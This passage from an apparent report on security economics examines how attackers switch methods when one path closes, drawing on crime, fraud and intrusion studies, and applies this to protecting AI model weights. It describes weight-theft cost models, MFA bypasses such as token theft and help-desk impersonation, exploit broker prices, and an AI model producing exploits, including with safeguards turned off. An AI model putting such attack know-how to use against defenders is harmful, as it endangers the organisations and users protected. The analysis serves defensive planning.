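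The ordinary user's protection also depends on the cost of an attack. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, describes a simple model from a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues, in which the value of an exploit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw. In an invented example, a flaw in a niche program might yield $10 from each of 500 victims, or $5,000. That would justify spending $500 on an AI model's time, but not $20,000 on an expert's. AI also helps attackers with reconnaissance and choosing targets, according to *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. As these costs fall, fewer people can count on being too much trouble to attack, a protection that prized targets never had.

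### Why attackers keep their old exploits

Taking a new path often requires building new tools. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, proposed that attackers put off this work while their old tools still bring in enough. In their model, an exploit is expensive to develop but cheap to keep running, and the number of machines it works on shrinks slowly as owners install patches.

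Let *C* be the cost of a new exploit, *r* the income from each machine, *N* the total number of machines, and *a* the extra share of them that the new exploit would open. The attacker postpones the new exploit if

*C* / (*rN*) > *a* × *δ* / (*λ* + *δ*)

where *λ* is the rate at which owners patch and *δ* is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. Suppose a new exploit costs as much as the income from 5% of all machines, and the two rates are equal. It is then worth developing straight away only if it opens at least another 10% of machines. When two flaws affect the same version of a program, the second opens no new machines at all. An attacker who can already exploit one of them should ignore the other.

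To test the model, Allodi and colleagues used records they collected in 2013 from Symantec's security software on more than a million computers, covering up to three years of attacks on each. They could not see when attackers adopted an exploit, so they took pairs of attacks on the same machine, identified the flaw each attack used, and measured the time between the two attacks. This gave them about 2.3 million observations.

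The attackers were slow to switch exploits. For about 800 days, a machine was more likely to face another attack on the old flaw than an attack on a new one. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. Allodi and Massacci had found in an earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), that an exploit lasted two years before a new one replaced it.

Attackers also rarely used two flaws in the same version of a program, as the model predicts, although the results for server software were mixed. The clearest exception was Internet Explorer 7, where the published code for exploiting one flaw was a rearrangement of the code for the other, with different variable names. The second exploit therefore took almost no extra work to make, so this exception is consistent with the idea that the work of making new tools holds attackers back.

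The model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The records cover one company's customers and only the attacks its software recognised, which probably makes old exploits look more common than they were. The delays may also have other causes, such as a shortage of exploit writers or difficulty buying the parts of an attack. Allodi and colleagues argued that the competitive underground trade in exploits counts against a shortage of writers, but they could not test either explanation.

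A bigger problem with using these delays against the substitution argument is that most of the attackers still had machines their old exploits worked on. Patching reduces a mass attacker's income gradually, so it makes sense to wait before switching. A thief with one target loses the whole prize as soon as the target blocks his method, and gains nothing by persisting with it. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers do not switch before they need to, but much weaker evidence of how quickly they switch once they must.

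Allodi and colleagues also limited their model to mass attackers, excluding those who study a victim closely and use flaws that nobody else knows about. They advise that a firm might do better to filter out the one exploit in wide use than to update the whole program. That may be sensible for a firm that faces only mass attacks, but a thief who wants that particular firm's data can use one of the program's other flaws.

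A committed thief can also reuse much of the work already done. In the invented example, trickery and exploits share their last two steps, reaching the weights and copying them out. If an attacker has already prepared for those steps when the developer closes the trickery path, they need to spend only the $0.85 million for a new way in, not the full $1 million.

### Which attackers will switch

"Commodity" attackers are at the other extreme from the committed thief. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2015) models them as attackers who buy their tools and can only adjust the settings. If a defender fixes every flaw that the purchased tool can use, such an attacker has no other path until someone sells a better tool.

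Applying the four premises to different attackers gives roughly the following picture.

| Attacker | Premise most likely to fail | Likely response when one path closes |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal who attacks millions of accounts | Wants this particular asset | Carries on against other users |
| Amateur with purchased tools | Can afford another path | Gives up or waits for a new tool |
| Disgruntled employee | Can afford another path | Tries whatever else their own access allows |
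| Criminal syndicate after the weights | Can afford another path, once the cheap ones are closed | Switches until the price is too high |
| State operation with top priority | None clearly | Switches |

The premises often fail among ordinary offenders, so displacement is far from automatic. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a 2008 review found displacement in 26% of the instances where researchers had looked for it.

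The argument is strongest for an attacker who is well funded, patient and set on one asset. Such an attacker can afford the more expensive paths, has time to study the target and build new tools, and will not pursue a different one instead. NIST's guide similarly says that more sophisticated attackers are likely to move towards the path of least resistance, though it warns that their responses are not always predictable.

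Even a state does not start out knowing every path into a developer's network. It has to probe for them, and each probe risks exposing the operation. A developer that conceals the layout of its defences and watches for reconnaissance can make it harder for an attacker to switch paths, even if some other paths remain open.

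## How far hijackers, thieves and card fraudsters switched

Substitution is easiest to measure where victims report nearly every attack. A hijacking makes the news, and insurers require car owners to report a theft to the police before claiming. Researchers can therefore compare what attackers did before and after a new control, which is rarely possible with stolen computer files.

### Metal detectors and embassy walls

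In a 1978 study, the economist William Landes found that there were far fewer hijackings after US airports installed metal detectors in 1973. He studied only hijackings, which left open whether would-be hijackers did something else instead.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for the answer in quarterly data on attacks by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988, separated by type. They used a method called vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type. To this they added terms for six policies. In simplified form:

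attacks of type *i* this quarter = effect of recent attacks of all types + *βᵢ* × (1 if the policy is in force, otherwise 0) + chance

Here *βᵢ* is the change in attacks of type *i* that came with the policy. If it is negative for hijackings and positive for kidnappings, attackers have probably switched from hijacking to kidnapping. The results for three of the policies are below.

| Policy | Attacks that fell | Attacks that rose |
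|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors in airports | Hijackings, diplomatic incidents | Hostage sieges, kidnappings, assassinations |
| Fortified embassies (long run) | Hostage sieges | Assassinations |
| US "get tough" policy (two laws in 1984, a raid on Libya in 1986) | No noticeable long-term change | No noticeable long-term change |

Enders estimated that complex attacks such as kidnappings replaced hijackings one for one, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. A 2006 review that pooled the available evaluations came to a similar result. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime policies, the review found that airport security reduced hijackings but added about 6.8 attacks of other kinds per period studied, with no significant effect on the two combined. CrimeSolutions still rates airport security "Promising"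 because the rating covers only hijackings. An airline might reasonably judge the detectors by hijackings alone, but a government responsible for everyone's safety would want to know the total.

Even the total number of attacks can mislead, because some attacks do more harm than others. According to the NSF, the US science funding agency, Sandler concluded that attackers had begun to bypass well-protected buildings and attack people instead. This shift, which criminologists would call malign displacement, may have reduced the number of recorded incidents, but it increased the harm to people.

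None of these studies had a comparison group without metal detectors, so anything else that changed in 1973 could have affected the results. The finding of no significant effect on the total also does not establish that there was no effect, since attacks are rare and their numbers vary a lot from quarter to quarter. The evidence was thin too, as the 2006 reviewers found that only about 3% of the peer-reviewed articles on terrorism they surveyed analysed any data.

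### A quarter of the time

Ordinary offenders switch less. The 26% figure in the previous section comes from Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers's 2009 review of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with better locks or lighting. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, they started with more than 200 evaluations and found 102 that allowed some check for side effects. These contained 574 separate checks, and two reviewers examined each one.

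Diffusion of benefits appeared in 27% of the checks, about as often as displacement. Only 13 of the studies had enough data to compare the size of these side effects with the original gain. In those studies, any displacement cancelled only part of the gain. A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered 43 studies of larger areas and also found that displacement was uncommon.

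These percentages are shares of checks rather than crimes, so a project that moved nearly all its burglaries to the next street would count the same as one that moved a few. The reviewers also recorded only whether the results were "consistent with" displacement, and many of the original studies were too weakly designed to show whether it had occurred.

A larger problem is that most of the researchers focused on nearby streets. Only 5% of the studies considered whether offenders had moved to another time of day or week, and only 14% of the checks looked for a switch to other kinds of target. Researchers could easily miss an offender who stayed in the same street but changed methods, which is the kind of switch that matters most to a company guarding one asset.

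Still, many offenders probably give up. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43% said they would look for another opportunity after something prevented a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day.

### Locks on new cars, or on every car

Cars provide a more direct test of what happens when a defender leaves an easy alternative open. In the 1960s and 1970s several countries introduced steering column locks, which stop a thief from steering a car without its key. In Britain, only new cars got them, under an agreement that covered every new car by January 1971. West Germany required anti-theft devices on new cars and most new motorcycles from July 1961, and gave owners of existing ones until the end of June 1962 to fit them.

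In *Crime As Opportunity*, Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues studied the British locks for the Home Office. For 1969, before the locks, and again for 1973, they took the last 20 cars recorded as stolen and the last 20 recorded as taken without permission at each of London's 23 main divisional police stations. Cars up to three years old fell from 20.9% of the sample to 5.1%, although their share of the cars on the road had grown slightly. New vans, lorries and motorcycles, which had no such locks, became a slightly larger share of thefts over the same years, so it is unlikely that thieves had lost interest in new vehicles.

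The risk of theft fell by about two-thirds for new cars and nearly doubled for older ones. Nationally, vehicle thefts rose 42% between 1969 and 1973, according to Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (1994).

It would be wrong to blame displacement for the whole rise in thefts of older cars. Suppose that London followed the national trend, so that for every 100 thefts in 1969 there were 142 in 1973. The sample's percentages then give these numbers:

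| | 1969 | 1973 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cars | 21 | 7 | −14 |
| Older cars | 79 | 135 | +56 |
| Total | 100 | 142 | +42 |

If the locks had prevented no thefts and only moved them, new cars without them would have kept their 20.9% share, or about 30 of the 142 thefts. Thieves took 7, so the locks would have redirected about 22 thefts (calculated from unrounded figures) to older cars, two-fifths of the increase of 56. Even with complete displacement, most of the rise came from something else, such as a general growth in car crime. Mayhew and colleagues attributed only part of it to redirected thieves.

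The result was better in Germany, where thieves could not turn to older cars. Thefts of all motor vehicles fell by 20% between 1960 and 1963, though the immediate effect on cars alone is unknown. Early reports put the fall in car thefts at 63%, which people long believed, but Webb explained that this was a counting error because the police figures included motorcycles in 1960 but not in 1963. The rate of theft per vehicle kept falling for several years, and car theft stayed low for decades while thefts from inside cars rose steeply.

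The German rules still left thieves an alternative, because they exempted mopeds that could not reach 25 km/h, and even a locked motorcycle was easy to wheel or carry away. By 1980, mopeds and motorcycles made up 70% of all vehicle thefts. When Germany then began to enforce helmet use, these thefts fell sharply, but thieves did not go back to cars. Webb mentions a suggestion that the sudden protection of all cars had broken young people's habit of stealing them. By the 1980s, many potential thieves may never have learned how to steal a car.

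Germany and Britain differed in more than their rules on locks, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it persuaded the British researchers, who argued in *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft*, their 1980 account of the study, that owners would benefit properly only if the whole class of cars became secure at the same time. In the longer run, as older cars were scrapped, the rate of vehicle theft in England and Wales levelled off. A smaller share of the stolen cars was recovered, though, which suggests that the locks had discouraged joyriders more than professionals.

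### Immobilisers and the price of the car

The engine immobiliser allowed a cleaner test. It blocks a car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition, so a thief can't start the engine by hot-wiring it. The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998, and manufacturers began fitting them to different models at different times.

van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used these differences to separate the effect of the device from that of a car's age or the general trend in crime. They calculated theft rates for 24 models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, by the age of the car, and estimated

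ln(theft rate) = *β* × (share of cars with an immobiliser) + *δ* × (1 for older cars once protected ones were on sale, otherwise 0) + adjustments for model, age, year and year of manufacture

A negative *β* means the device protects the cars that have it, and a positive *δ* means thieves have moved to cars that don't. *β* was −0.72 when *δ* was left out and −0.46 when *δ* was included, with *δ* estimated at 0.26.

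These numbers are changes in a logarithm, and large changes need converting to percentages. The working paper treats them as percentages already, reporting a 72% reduction in risk for protected cars, a 26% increase for older ones and a net reduction of 46%. A coefficient of −0.72 means that the theft rate was 51% lower for protected cars than for unprotected ones, which agrees with the raw figures of 1.9 and 3.9 thefts a year per 1,000 cars. Compared with the time before protected cars went on sale, the risk to protected cars was 37% lower and the risk to older cars 30% higher. The published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net reduction at 40%.

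The estimate for older cars has a standard error of 0.13, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no displacement to an increase of about two-thirds. Dutch number plates reveal roughly how old a car is, so thieves could tell which cars to try, whereas they can't tell which cars have a hidden tracker.

The benefit also depended heavily on the type of car. Converted to percentages in the same way, the estimates are:

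| Type of car | Reduction in theft rate |
|---|---|
| City car | 49% |
| Economy | 53% |
| Compact | 29% |
| Mid-size | 27% |
| Executive | 15% (could be chance) |

Immobilisers worked worst for owners of executive cars, who needed them most. Before the device became standard, thieves took fairly new executive cars about four times as often as city cars. The device probably worked less well for them because professionals stole expensive cars for resale and had good reason to find another way to take them, while people who wanted a ride home stole cheap cars from the street and gave up when hot-wiring failed.

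Some thieves got around the protection by taking keys from showrooms, from jackets in restaurants and from owners' homes, or by lifting the whole car onto a lorry. After about ten years, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. But only a minority of offenders seem to have changed methods, because the theft rate of protected cars stayed low throughout the decade.

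An immobiliser cost about €50, and *The engine immobiliser* reports that fitting 34 cars with one prevented one theft. Each prevented theft cost €1,700. Van Ours and Vollaard cite a British estimate that a vehicle theft costs society about €6,600, so the rule was well worth having despite the displacement. Displacement also fades as unprotected cars disappear from the roads. In the United States, where immobilisers spread more slowly and without a legal requirement, Farrell credits them with much of the 72% to 85% fall in vehicle theft over the three decades after 1991. This national trend is weaker evidence than the Dutch comparison between car models, because many other things changed over those decades.

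### Chip and PIN

Thieves can also attack the same victim by a different route. When UK banks moved from signatures to chip and PIN, at a cost of just over £1 billion, a thief with someone else's card could no longer pay in a shop by forging a signature. But the banks' customers still used their cards abroad and online.

Böhme and Moore (2010) compared what the banks had expected with what happened.

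| Kind of fraud | Protection after the change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen cards in the UK | PIN | Fell, as the banks had expected |
| Face-to-face payments in UK shops | Chip and PIN | Fell |
| Cloned UK cards at foreign cash machines | Often none, since many machines did not check the chip | Rose steeply |
| Card-not-present payments, such as online purchases | None from the chip or PIN | Rose much further than the banks had forecast |

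The banks misjudged the paths they left open, though they were right about the ones they were closing. According to Böhme and Moore, they failed to anticipate how quickly fraudsters would adapt. Many banks later gave customers card readers that checked the PIN for online payments too.

The rise in cash-machine fraud abroad is the clearer sign of substitution. Criminals continued to clone UK cards and needed to change only where they withdrew the money. Switching was easy because most of their equipment and skills were still useful. Card-not-present fraud is harder to interpret because people were also buying much more online. Some of the increase would have happened without chip and PIN, and no comparable country-wide group of customers kept the old cards.

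### Many offenders or one

In all these cases, offenders switched most where the control left a close alternative. Hijackers could take hostages elsewhere, car thieves could find the same model without a lock, and fraudsters could use the same cloned card in another country. Many offenders stopped where the nearest alternative was inconvenient or required new skills.

Some offenders may be very likely to switch even when measured displacement is low. Suppose that a new lock blocks 100 car thieves, of whom 70 are joyriders and 30 are professionals. If all the joyriders give up and all the professionals find another way, researchers will measure 30% displacement, even though every professional switched. The Dutch estimates suggest that offenders do differ in this way, with a large effect on cheap cars and perhaps none on executive ones.

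An AI developer worried about a state stealing its model weights faces an attacker more like a professional criminal or a terrorist group. Enders and Sandler treated terrorist groups as behaving like firms, which shift their limited resources when one activity becomes more expensive. If their estimate of one-for-one substitution is right, it is a better guide to a committed attacker than the 26% from ordinary crime prevention. The comparison is imperfect because a terrorist group can choose among many targets, while someone who wants one company's weights has to find another path into that company or its suppliers.

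Success is also measured differently. A 40% reduction in car theft is an excellent result for a country because each car that isn't stolen is a separate gain. A developer with one model to protect loses it the first time an attacker succeeds, however many others gave up. The bank's experience after chip and PIN therefore offers the developer little reassurance, because shop fraud fell and the bank could make up its losses elsewhere while it worked on the next route fraudsters used.

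The car cases suggest that a control can delay even professionals. Thieves took about a decade to master reprogramming a car's electronics, though they had less need to hurry while they could steal keys. The fraudsters who cloned cards adapted much faster because they already had almost everything they needed. How long a control delays determined thieves therefore depends largely on how much of their old method still works.

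## How intruders changed methods when one was blocked

Nobody can fully count computer intrusions, because many victims never notice them and others keep quiet. Security firms have partial records from filtering customers' e-mail and investigating break-ins. These records cover three cases in which defenders made a popular method harder and attackers turned to others.

### Macros in Office files

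A macro is a small program inside an Office document. Criminals used to email documents with harmful macros and persuade recipients to turn the macros on. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block one kind of macro by default, and in February 2022 that it would block a second kind in files from the internet.

Proofpoint, an e-mail security firm, reported in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same months, campaigns that used Windows shortcuts or container files (which hold other files, as a ZIP archive does) rose by nearly 175%. Microsoft's block on macros relied on a label that marks downloaded files, and a document inside a container could arrive without that label.

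Evidence on individual groups makes it less likely that newcomers with different habits had replaced the old attackers. Of the 15 groups that Proofpoint saw using one type of container file, more than half started after January 2022, and at least ten groups started using shortcut files after February.

The groups switched methods early. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* reports that Microsoft withdrew the second block in July 2022 after customers complained, then soon reinstated it. By then macro attachments had already fallen by two-thirds. The attackers in Allodi and colleagues' study kept their old exploits for years because enough machines remained vulnerable. The groups using macros, by contrast, had been warned that they would lose access to most of their targets at once, and they could switch easily because their mailing lists, cover stories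 and malware still worked.

Predicting which methods attackers would switch to was harder. Proofpoint's researchers had expected them to favour Excel add-in files, but use of those files rose only slightly. The British banks had similarly misjudged where fraud would move after chip and PIN.

The percentages don't show whether the total number of attacks fell. Computer Weekly reported that campaigns with the second kind of macro fell by about 49, from just under 70 in October 2021 to just over 21 in June 2022. A 175% rise in containers and shortcuts would offset that only if attackers were already running about 28 such campaigns a month. A single large gang can also distort the counts. The group behind the Emotet malware caused a spike in one kind of macro in March 2022 and then largely stopped.

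IBM's X-Force threat research team found that by 2023 the most popular container format of 2022 made up only 3% of container and archive deliveries, probably because e-mail filters had adapted. Attackers sent many OneNote files in the first three months of 2023 and then almost none, as Microsoft began blocking dangerous files embedded in them that April.

### A second check at login

Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone or a physical key, so a thief with only the password can no longer log in. Attackers have found several ways around this. Some steal a session token, the piece of data that keeps a user logged in after the check. Some intercept the login with a fake page that relays the victim's details to the real site. Others phone the help desk and pretend to be an employee who is locked out.

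In one set of intrusions described in TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, attackers who had broken into a company's remote-access device stole session tokens and used them to enter internal applications without completing a second authentication check. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm, one criminal group phoned help desks, posing as employees, and asked them to reset passwords and change multi-factor settings. Another spent the first half of 2025 phoning staff and persuading them to approve a fake version of a business application, which gave the group access to their companies' data. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* warns that such live conversations frequently get past traditional multi-factor checks.

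This switch is harder to measure than the one from macros because companies adopted multi-factor login at different times, which leaves no single date for a before-and-after comparison. E-mail phishing fell steadily as a way into Mandiant's clients, from 22% of cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, but better e-mail filters could explain much of that. Many attackers also have no need to switch yet. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary*, the short version of the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, only 23% of the suppliers it examined had fully fixed missing or badly secured multi-factor login on their cloud accounts.

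The help desk is a separate path into a developer's account. If a help-desk worker will register a new physical login key for any convincing caller, an attacker needs only a convincing call to get in.

Some criminals have turned to bribery. Mandiant found groups paying employees or contractors for their login details, an expense attackers would avoid if a stolen password were enough. These cases are few, though, and most of the malicious insiders Mandiant identified were North Koreans who had taken IT jobs, often under false names.

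### From phones and browsers to firewalls

The third case involves zero-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days used by attackers, counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Browsers accounted for less than 10%, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Business software and devices reached a record 43, or 48% of the total. About half of those were in security and networking products, many of which sit where a company's network meets the internet.

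Charrier and colleagues take the fall in browser attacks as a sign that hardening works, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding. The number of exploited phone flaws fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, but then rose to 15. Part of that rise came from attacks that chained three or more flaws to reach one goal, so a higher count can mean that each attack has become harder.

Attackers responded differently depending on what they wanted. State espionage groups used just over half of their known zero-days on edge devices and security products. Breaking into a firewall is a good substitute for attacking a phone or browser when the attacker wants files from a company's servers. It doesn't help commercial spyware companies, whose customers want to read a particular person's phone, so those companies kept targeting phones and browsers and developed more elaborate attacks.

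Brokers who buy exploits publish what they will pay. The table gives the top offers from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, as TrendAI collected them.

| Target | Highest offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the owner | $7 million |
| Android phone, with no action by the owner | $5 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million |
| Common web-server software | $500,000 |
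| Microsoft SharePoint or Exchange, or SAP | $250,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network device | $100,000 |

In 2019 Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a phone exploit, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Its top offer for a router exploit was $100,000 around then. The phone price has since more than doubled, while the price for network devices has not changed. Crowdfense's Zapparoli said in TechNadu's *Security Focus Shifts to Routers and Value of Exploit Tips Goes Up* that a buyer who cannot get into a target's phone may still get results from the router. On RAND's scale, a criminal syndicate with $1 million could afford the network device exploit but not the phone exploit.

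Brokers have linked higher prices to better defences. When Zerodium raised its Android offer to $2.5 million in 2019, it said that Google's and Samsung's security work had made full attacks very hard and slow to develop, Security Affairs reported. An offer doesn't show what was actually paid, however, and *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) puts that offer, and a $20 million one from the Russian broker Operation Zero, in a lower class of evidence than the $900,000 that the firm Azimuth reportedly received for its work on the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone.

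Even a genuine price is a poor measure of how hard a flaw is to find. TrendAI runs hacking contests that pay $150,000 to $250,000 for a full attack on a phone, a small fraction of what the broker Crowdfense offers. The phone's maker fixes flaws shown in a contest, whereas the broker's customers can keep using a flaw that stays secret. Much of the broker's price is therefore for repeated use, as in Schechter and Smith's formula. That price would rise if more governments wanted phone exploits, even if phones became no harder to attack. Supply also affects prices, and exploits for firewalls may be cheap because flaws in them are plentiful.

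Edge devices also attract intruders because most cannot run the usual monitoring software. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that attackers leave on such equipment, intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days, according to Mandiant. Companies that kept activity logs for the standard 90 days could not work out how the intruders had got in. An attack on a firewall can therefore be less likely to be detected than one on a phone, as well as cheaper.

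### How attackers get in now

Software exploits are now the most common way for intruders to get in, according to the two best-known annual surveys. The table shows each way in as a share of cases where investigators could identify it. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Way in | Mandiant, 2024 | Mandiant, 2025 | Verizon, 2025 edition | Verizon, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software exploits | Most common | 32% | 20% | 31% |
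| Phishing (Mandiant: e-mail only) | 14% | 6% | 16% | 16% |
| Voice phishing | — | 11% | — | — |
| Pretexting (deceiving someone with an invented story) | — | — | — | 6% |
| Stolen login details | 16% | 9% | 22% | 13% |
| Access gained from another intruder | 8% | 10% | — | — |
| Insiders | 5% | 6% | — | — |

Verizon's latest figures cover October 2024 to November 2025 and use data from almost a hundred organisations on 19,905 breaches. They exclude accidents and misuse by insiders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* and the password-management company Passwork reported the earlier figures for exploits and stolen login details.

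Mandiant gives its sample size as more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Its percentages by industry are consistent with about 400 investigations. If that is right, one percentage point is about four cases. The rise in insiders from 5% to 6% could easily be due to chance, but the fall in e-mail phishing is too large to be explained that way.

Some of the changes come from new categories. Verizon listed pretexting separately for the first time, and the new category took in some cases that would previously have counted as stolen login details. Under the old categories, stolen login details would have been the first step in 16% of breaches rather than 13%, according to Descope, a company that sells login software, so a third of the apparent fall from 22% is a change in counting. Attackers still used stolen login details at some stage in 39% of breaches.

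The mix of entry methods depends heavily on which cases one counts. Voice and e-mail phishing together make up 17% of cases in Mandiant's data, but phishing made up more than a third of cases in Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026*, a report from another incident-response team. When Mandiant looked only at break-ins to cloud services, voice phishing led with 23% and exploits made up 6%, SecurityWeek reported. The overall figures would mislead a company that keeps its most valuable files in the cloud.

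### Why a changing share does not prove switching

Shares add up to 100%, so if one falls, the others combined must rise. Suppose attackers make 100 successful intrusions, 20 of them with exploits, and defenders then prevent 35 of the other 80. Exploits now account for 20 of 65 intrusions, or 31%. This matches the rise in Verizon's figures, even though attackers haven't changed methods and still make only 20 intrusions with exploits.

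Exploits may also have become easier to use because organisations left more known flaws unfixed. In Verizon's data, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to deal with. Attackers who chose exploits for this reason might have done so even if nobody had improved login security.

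The attackers may differ from year to year. Financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41% of those Mandiant observed, while espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16%. If spies have always preferred exploits and criminals stolen passwords, this shift alone would change the mix of methods. Better evidence of switching would come from following the same attackers over time, as Proofpoint did in part with macros, or from comparing similar companies that adopted a control at different dates, as van Ours and Vollaard did with car models.

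### AI and the price of a software attack

Both surveys cover a period before the largest recent change in how much effort software attacks take. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year when AI directly caused breaches, although attackers were already using it to write more personal messages and work faster. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to.

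When a software maker releases a patch, an attacker can study it to find the flaw it fixes and then attack machines that have not installed it. This used to require scarce experts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser and 21 for the core of Windows, and the model produced eight working exploits from each set. The eight for Windows cost $15,700 in computing, or about $2,000 each, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build some exploits when the company turned off their safeguards.

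At $2,000, such an exploit is within the $10,000 budget of RAND's lone professional hacker. It is worth much less than a zero-day because it stops working once the target installs the patch, so its price isn't directly comparable with the brokers' prices. It also provides only one step on an attack path, giving an intruder who is already on a machine full control of it.

The cost of original research has fallen too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages that was then a candidate for a US standard. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, using roughly $100,000 of computing. The researcher who guided it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

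The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less, while the larger versions remain impractical to break. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observed that the attack extended tools specialists already knew and required no fundamentally new mathematics. No one had deployed HAWK, so nobody could use the attack to steal anything, but it shows what an expert search can cost. A criminal syndicate with $1 million could pay for ten searches on this scale, with no guarantee of finding anything.

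An AI model does not make an engineer cheaper to bribe or a guarded building easier to enter, so if it makes software exploits cheaper, the relative prices of these methods change. In the invented example, suppose AI cuts the cost of getting in by software exploits by 90%, from $0.85 million to $0.085 million. The whole path then costs $0.235 million instead of $1 million, while bribery still costs $3 million.

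The effect on the developer depends on the defenses it already has. If attackers can still trick its engineers, that path remains the cheapest at $0.2 million, and the cost of theft doesn't change. If login keys have closed that path, the cost of theft falls from $1 million to $0.235 million, which removes nearly all the benefit of the keys even though they work as well as before. If the developer had made its software secure enough to raise the total cost of the exploit path to $5 million, bribery would have been the weakest link. The same 90% cut in the cost of getting in would lower the cost of the exploit path to about $0.6 million and make it the weakest link again.

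As AI makes exploits cheaper, criminal gangs' costs approach those of states, which gain less because they already have exploits. Tricking people may become cheaper too, since the models that find flaws can also write convincing messages, so software will not necessarily become the weakest link everywhere.

### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models. Project Glasswing, announced with Mythos Preview, gave a limited group of critical infrastructure operators and other defenders access to the model, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026). One of the flaws Anthropic found, now patched, had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. HAWK is an even better example of defenders benefiting, because Anthropic told its designers about the attack in June, before the attack became public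 and before anyone relied on the scheme.

The argument is strong for zero-days. A repair removes the flaw for every attacker, including states that have been saving it. If a software maker runs an AI model on its own code until the model finds no more flaws, this raises the cost to break its product, much as Schechter's fixed rewards would. An attacker with the same model would probably have to search longer or more cleverly than the maker did, though one with a better model might not.

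Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the patch, and attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. SecurityWeek reported that Windows patches typically take seven days to reach 90% of a company's devices, with a forced restart on day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any device received the patch as an update. Anthropic warned that models now find bugs faster than people can check and repair them. If more discoveries mean more patches, an organisation that takes 43 days to install each one could become easier to attack during those weeks, even as the software improves.

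An AI developer can test and install fixes within hours on software it controls, but for a firewall or remote-access device it has to wait for the manufacturer to find the flaw and release a patch. Defenders are therefore likely to have the smallest advantage on the equipment that state espionage groups already favour.

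## What each further dollar of security buys

A company that has closed its most obvious weaknesses can decide how much more to spend by estimating the marginal return, which is the fall in expected loss, or the rise in the cost of theft, from one more dollar. In the best-known economic model of security spending, this return falls smoothly. When an attacker can choose between paths, the return can instead stay at zero over a wide range of spending and then suddenly become very large. A company that assumes a smooth decline may therefore stop spending too early or pay for protection it never gets.

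### A curve that flattens

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Let *v* be the information's vulnerability, the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more. Let *L* be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, and *z* the extra spending. *S*(*z*, *v*) is the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending. The firm's expected gain is then

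[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

It should keep spending until the next dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar.

One curve they considered is *S* = *v*/(1 + *az*), where *a* measures how effective the spending is. Suppose *v* is 80%, *L* is $500,000 and *a* is 0.00001. The expected loss starts at $400,000, and spending reduces it as follows.

| Spending | Chance an attack succeeds | Expected loss | Saved by the last $50,000 | Spending plus expected loss |
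|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80% | $400,000 | — | $400,000 |
| $50,000 | 53% | $267,000 | $133,000 | $317,000 |
| $100,000 | 40% | $200,000 | $67,000 | $300,000 |
| $150,000 | 32% | $160,000 | $40,000 | $310,000 |
| $200,000 | 27% | $133,000 | $27,000 | $333,000 |

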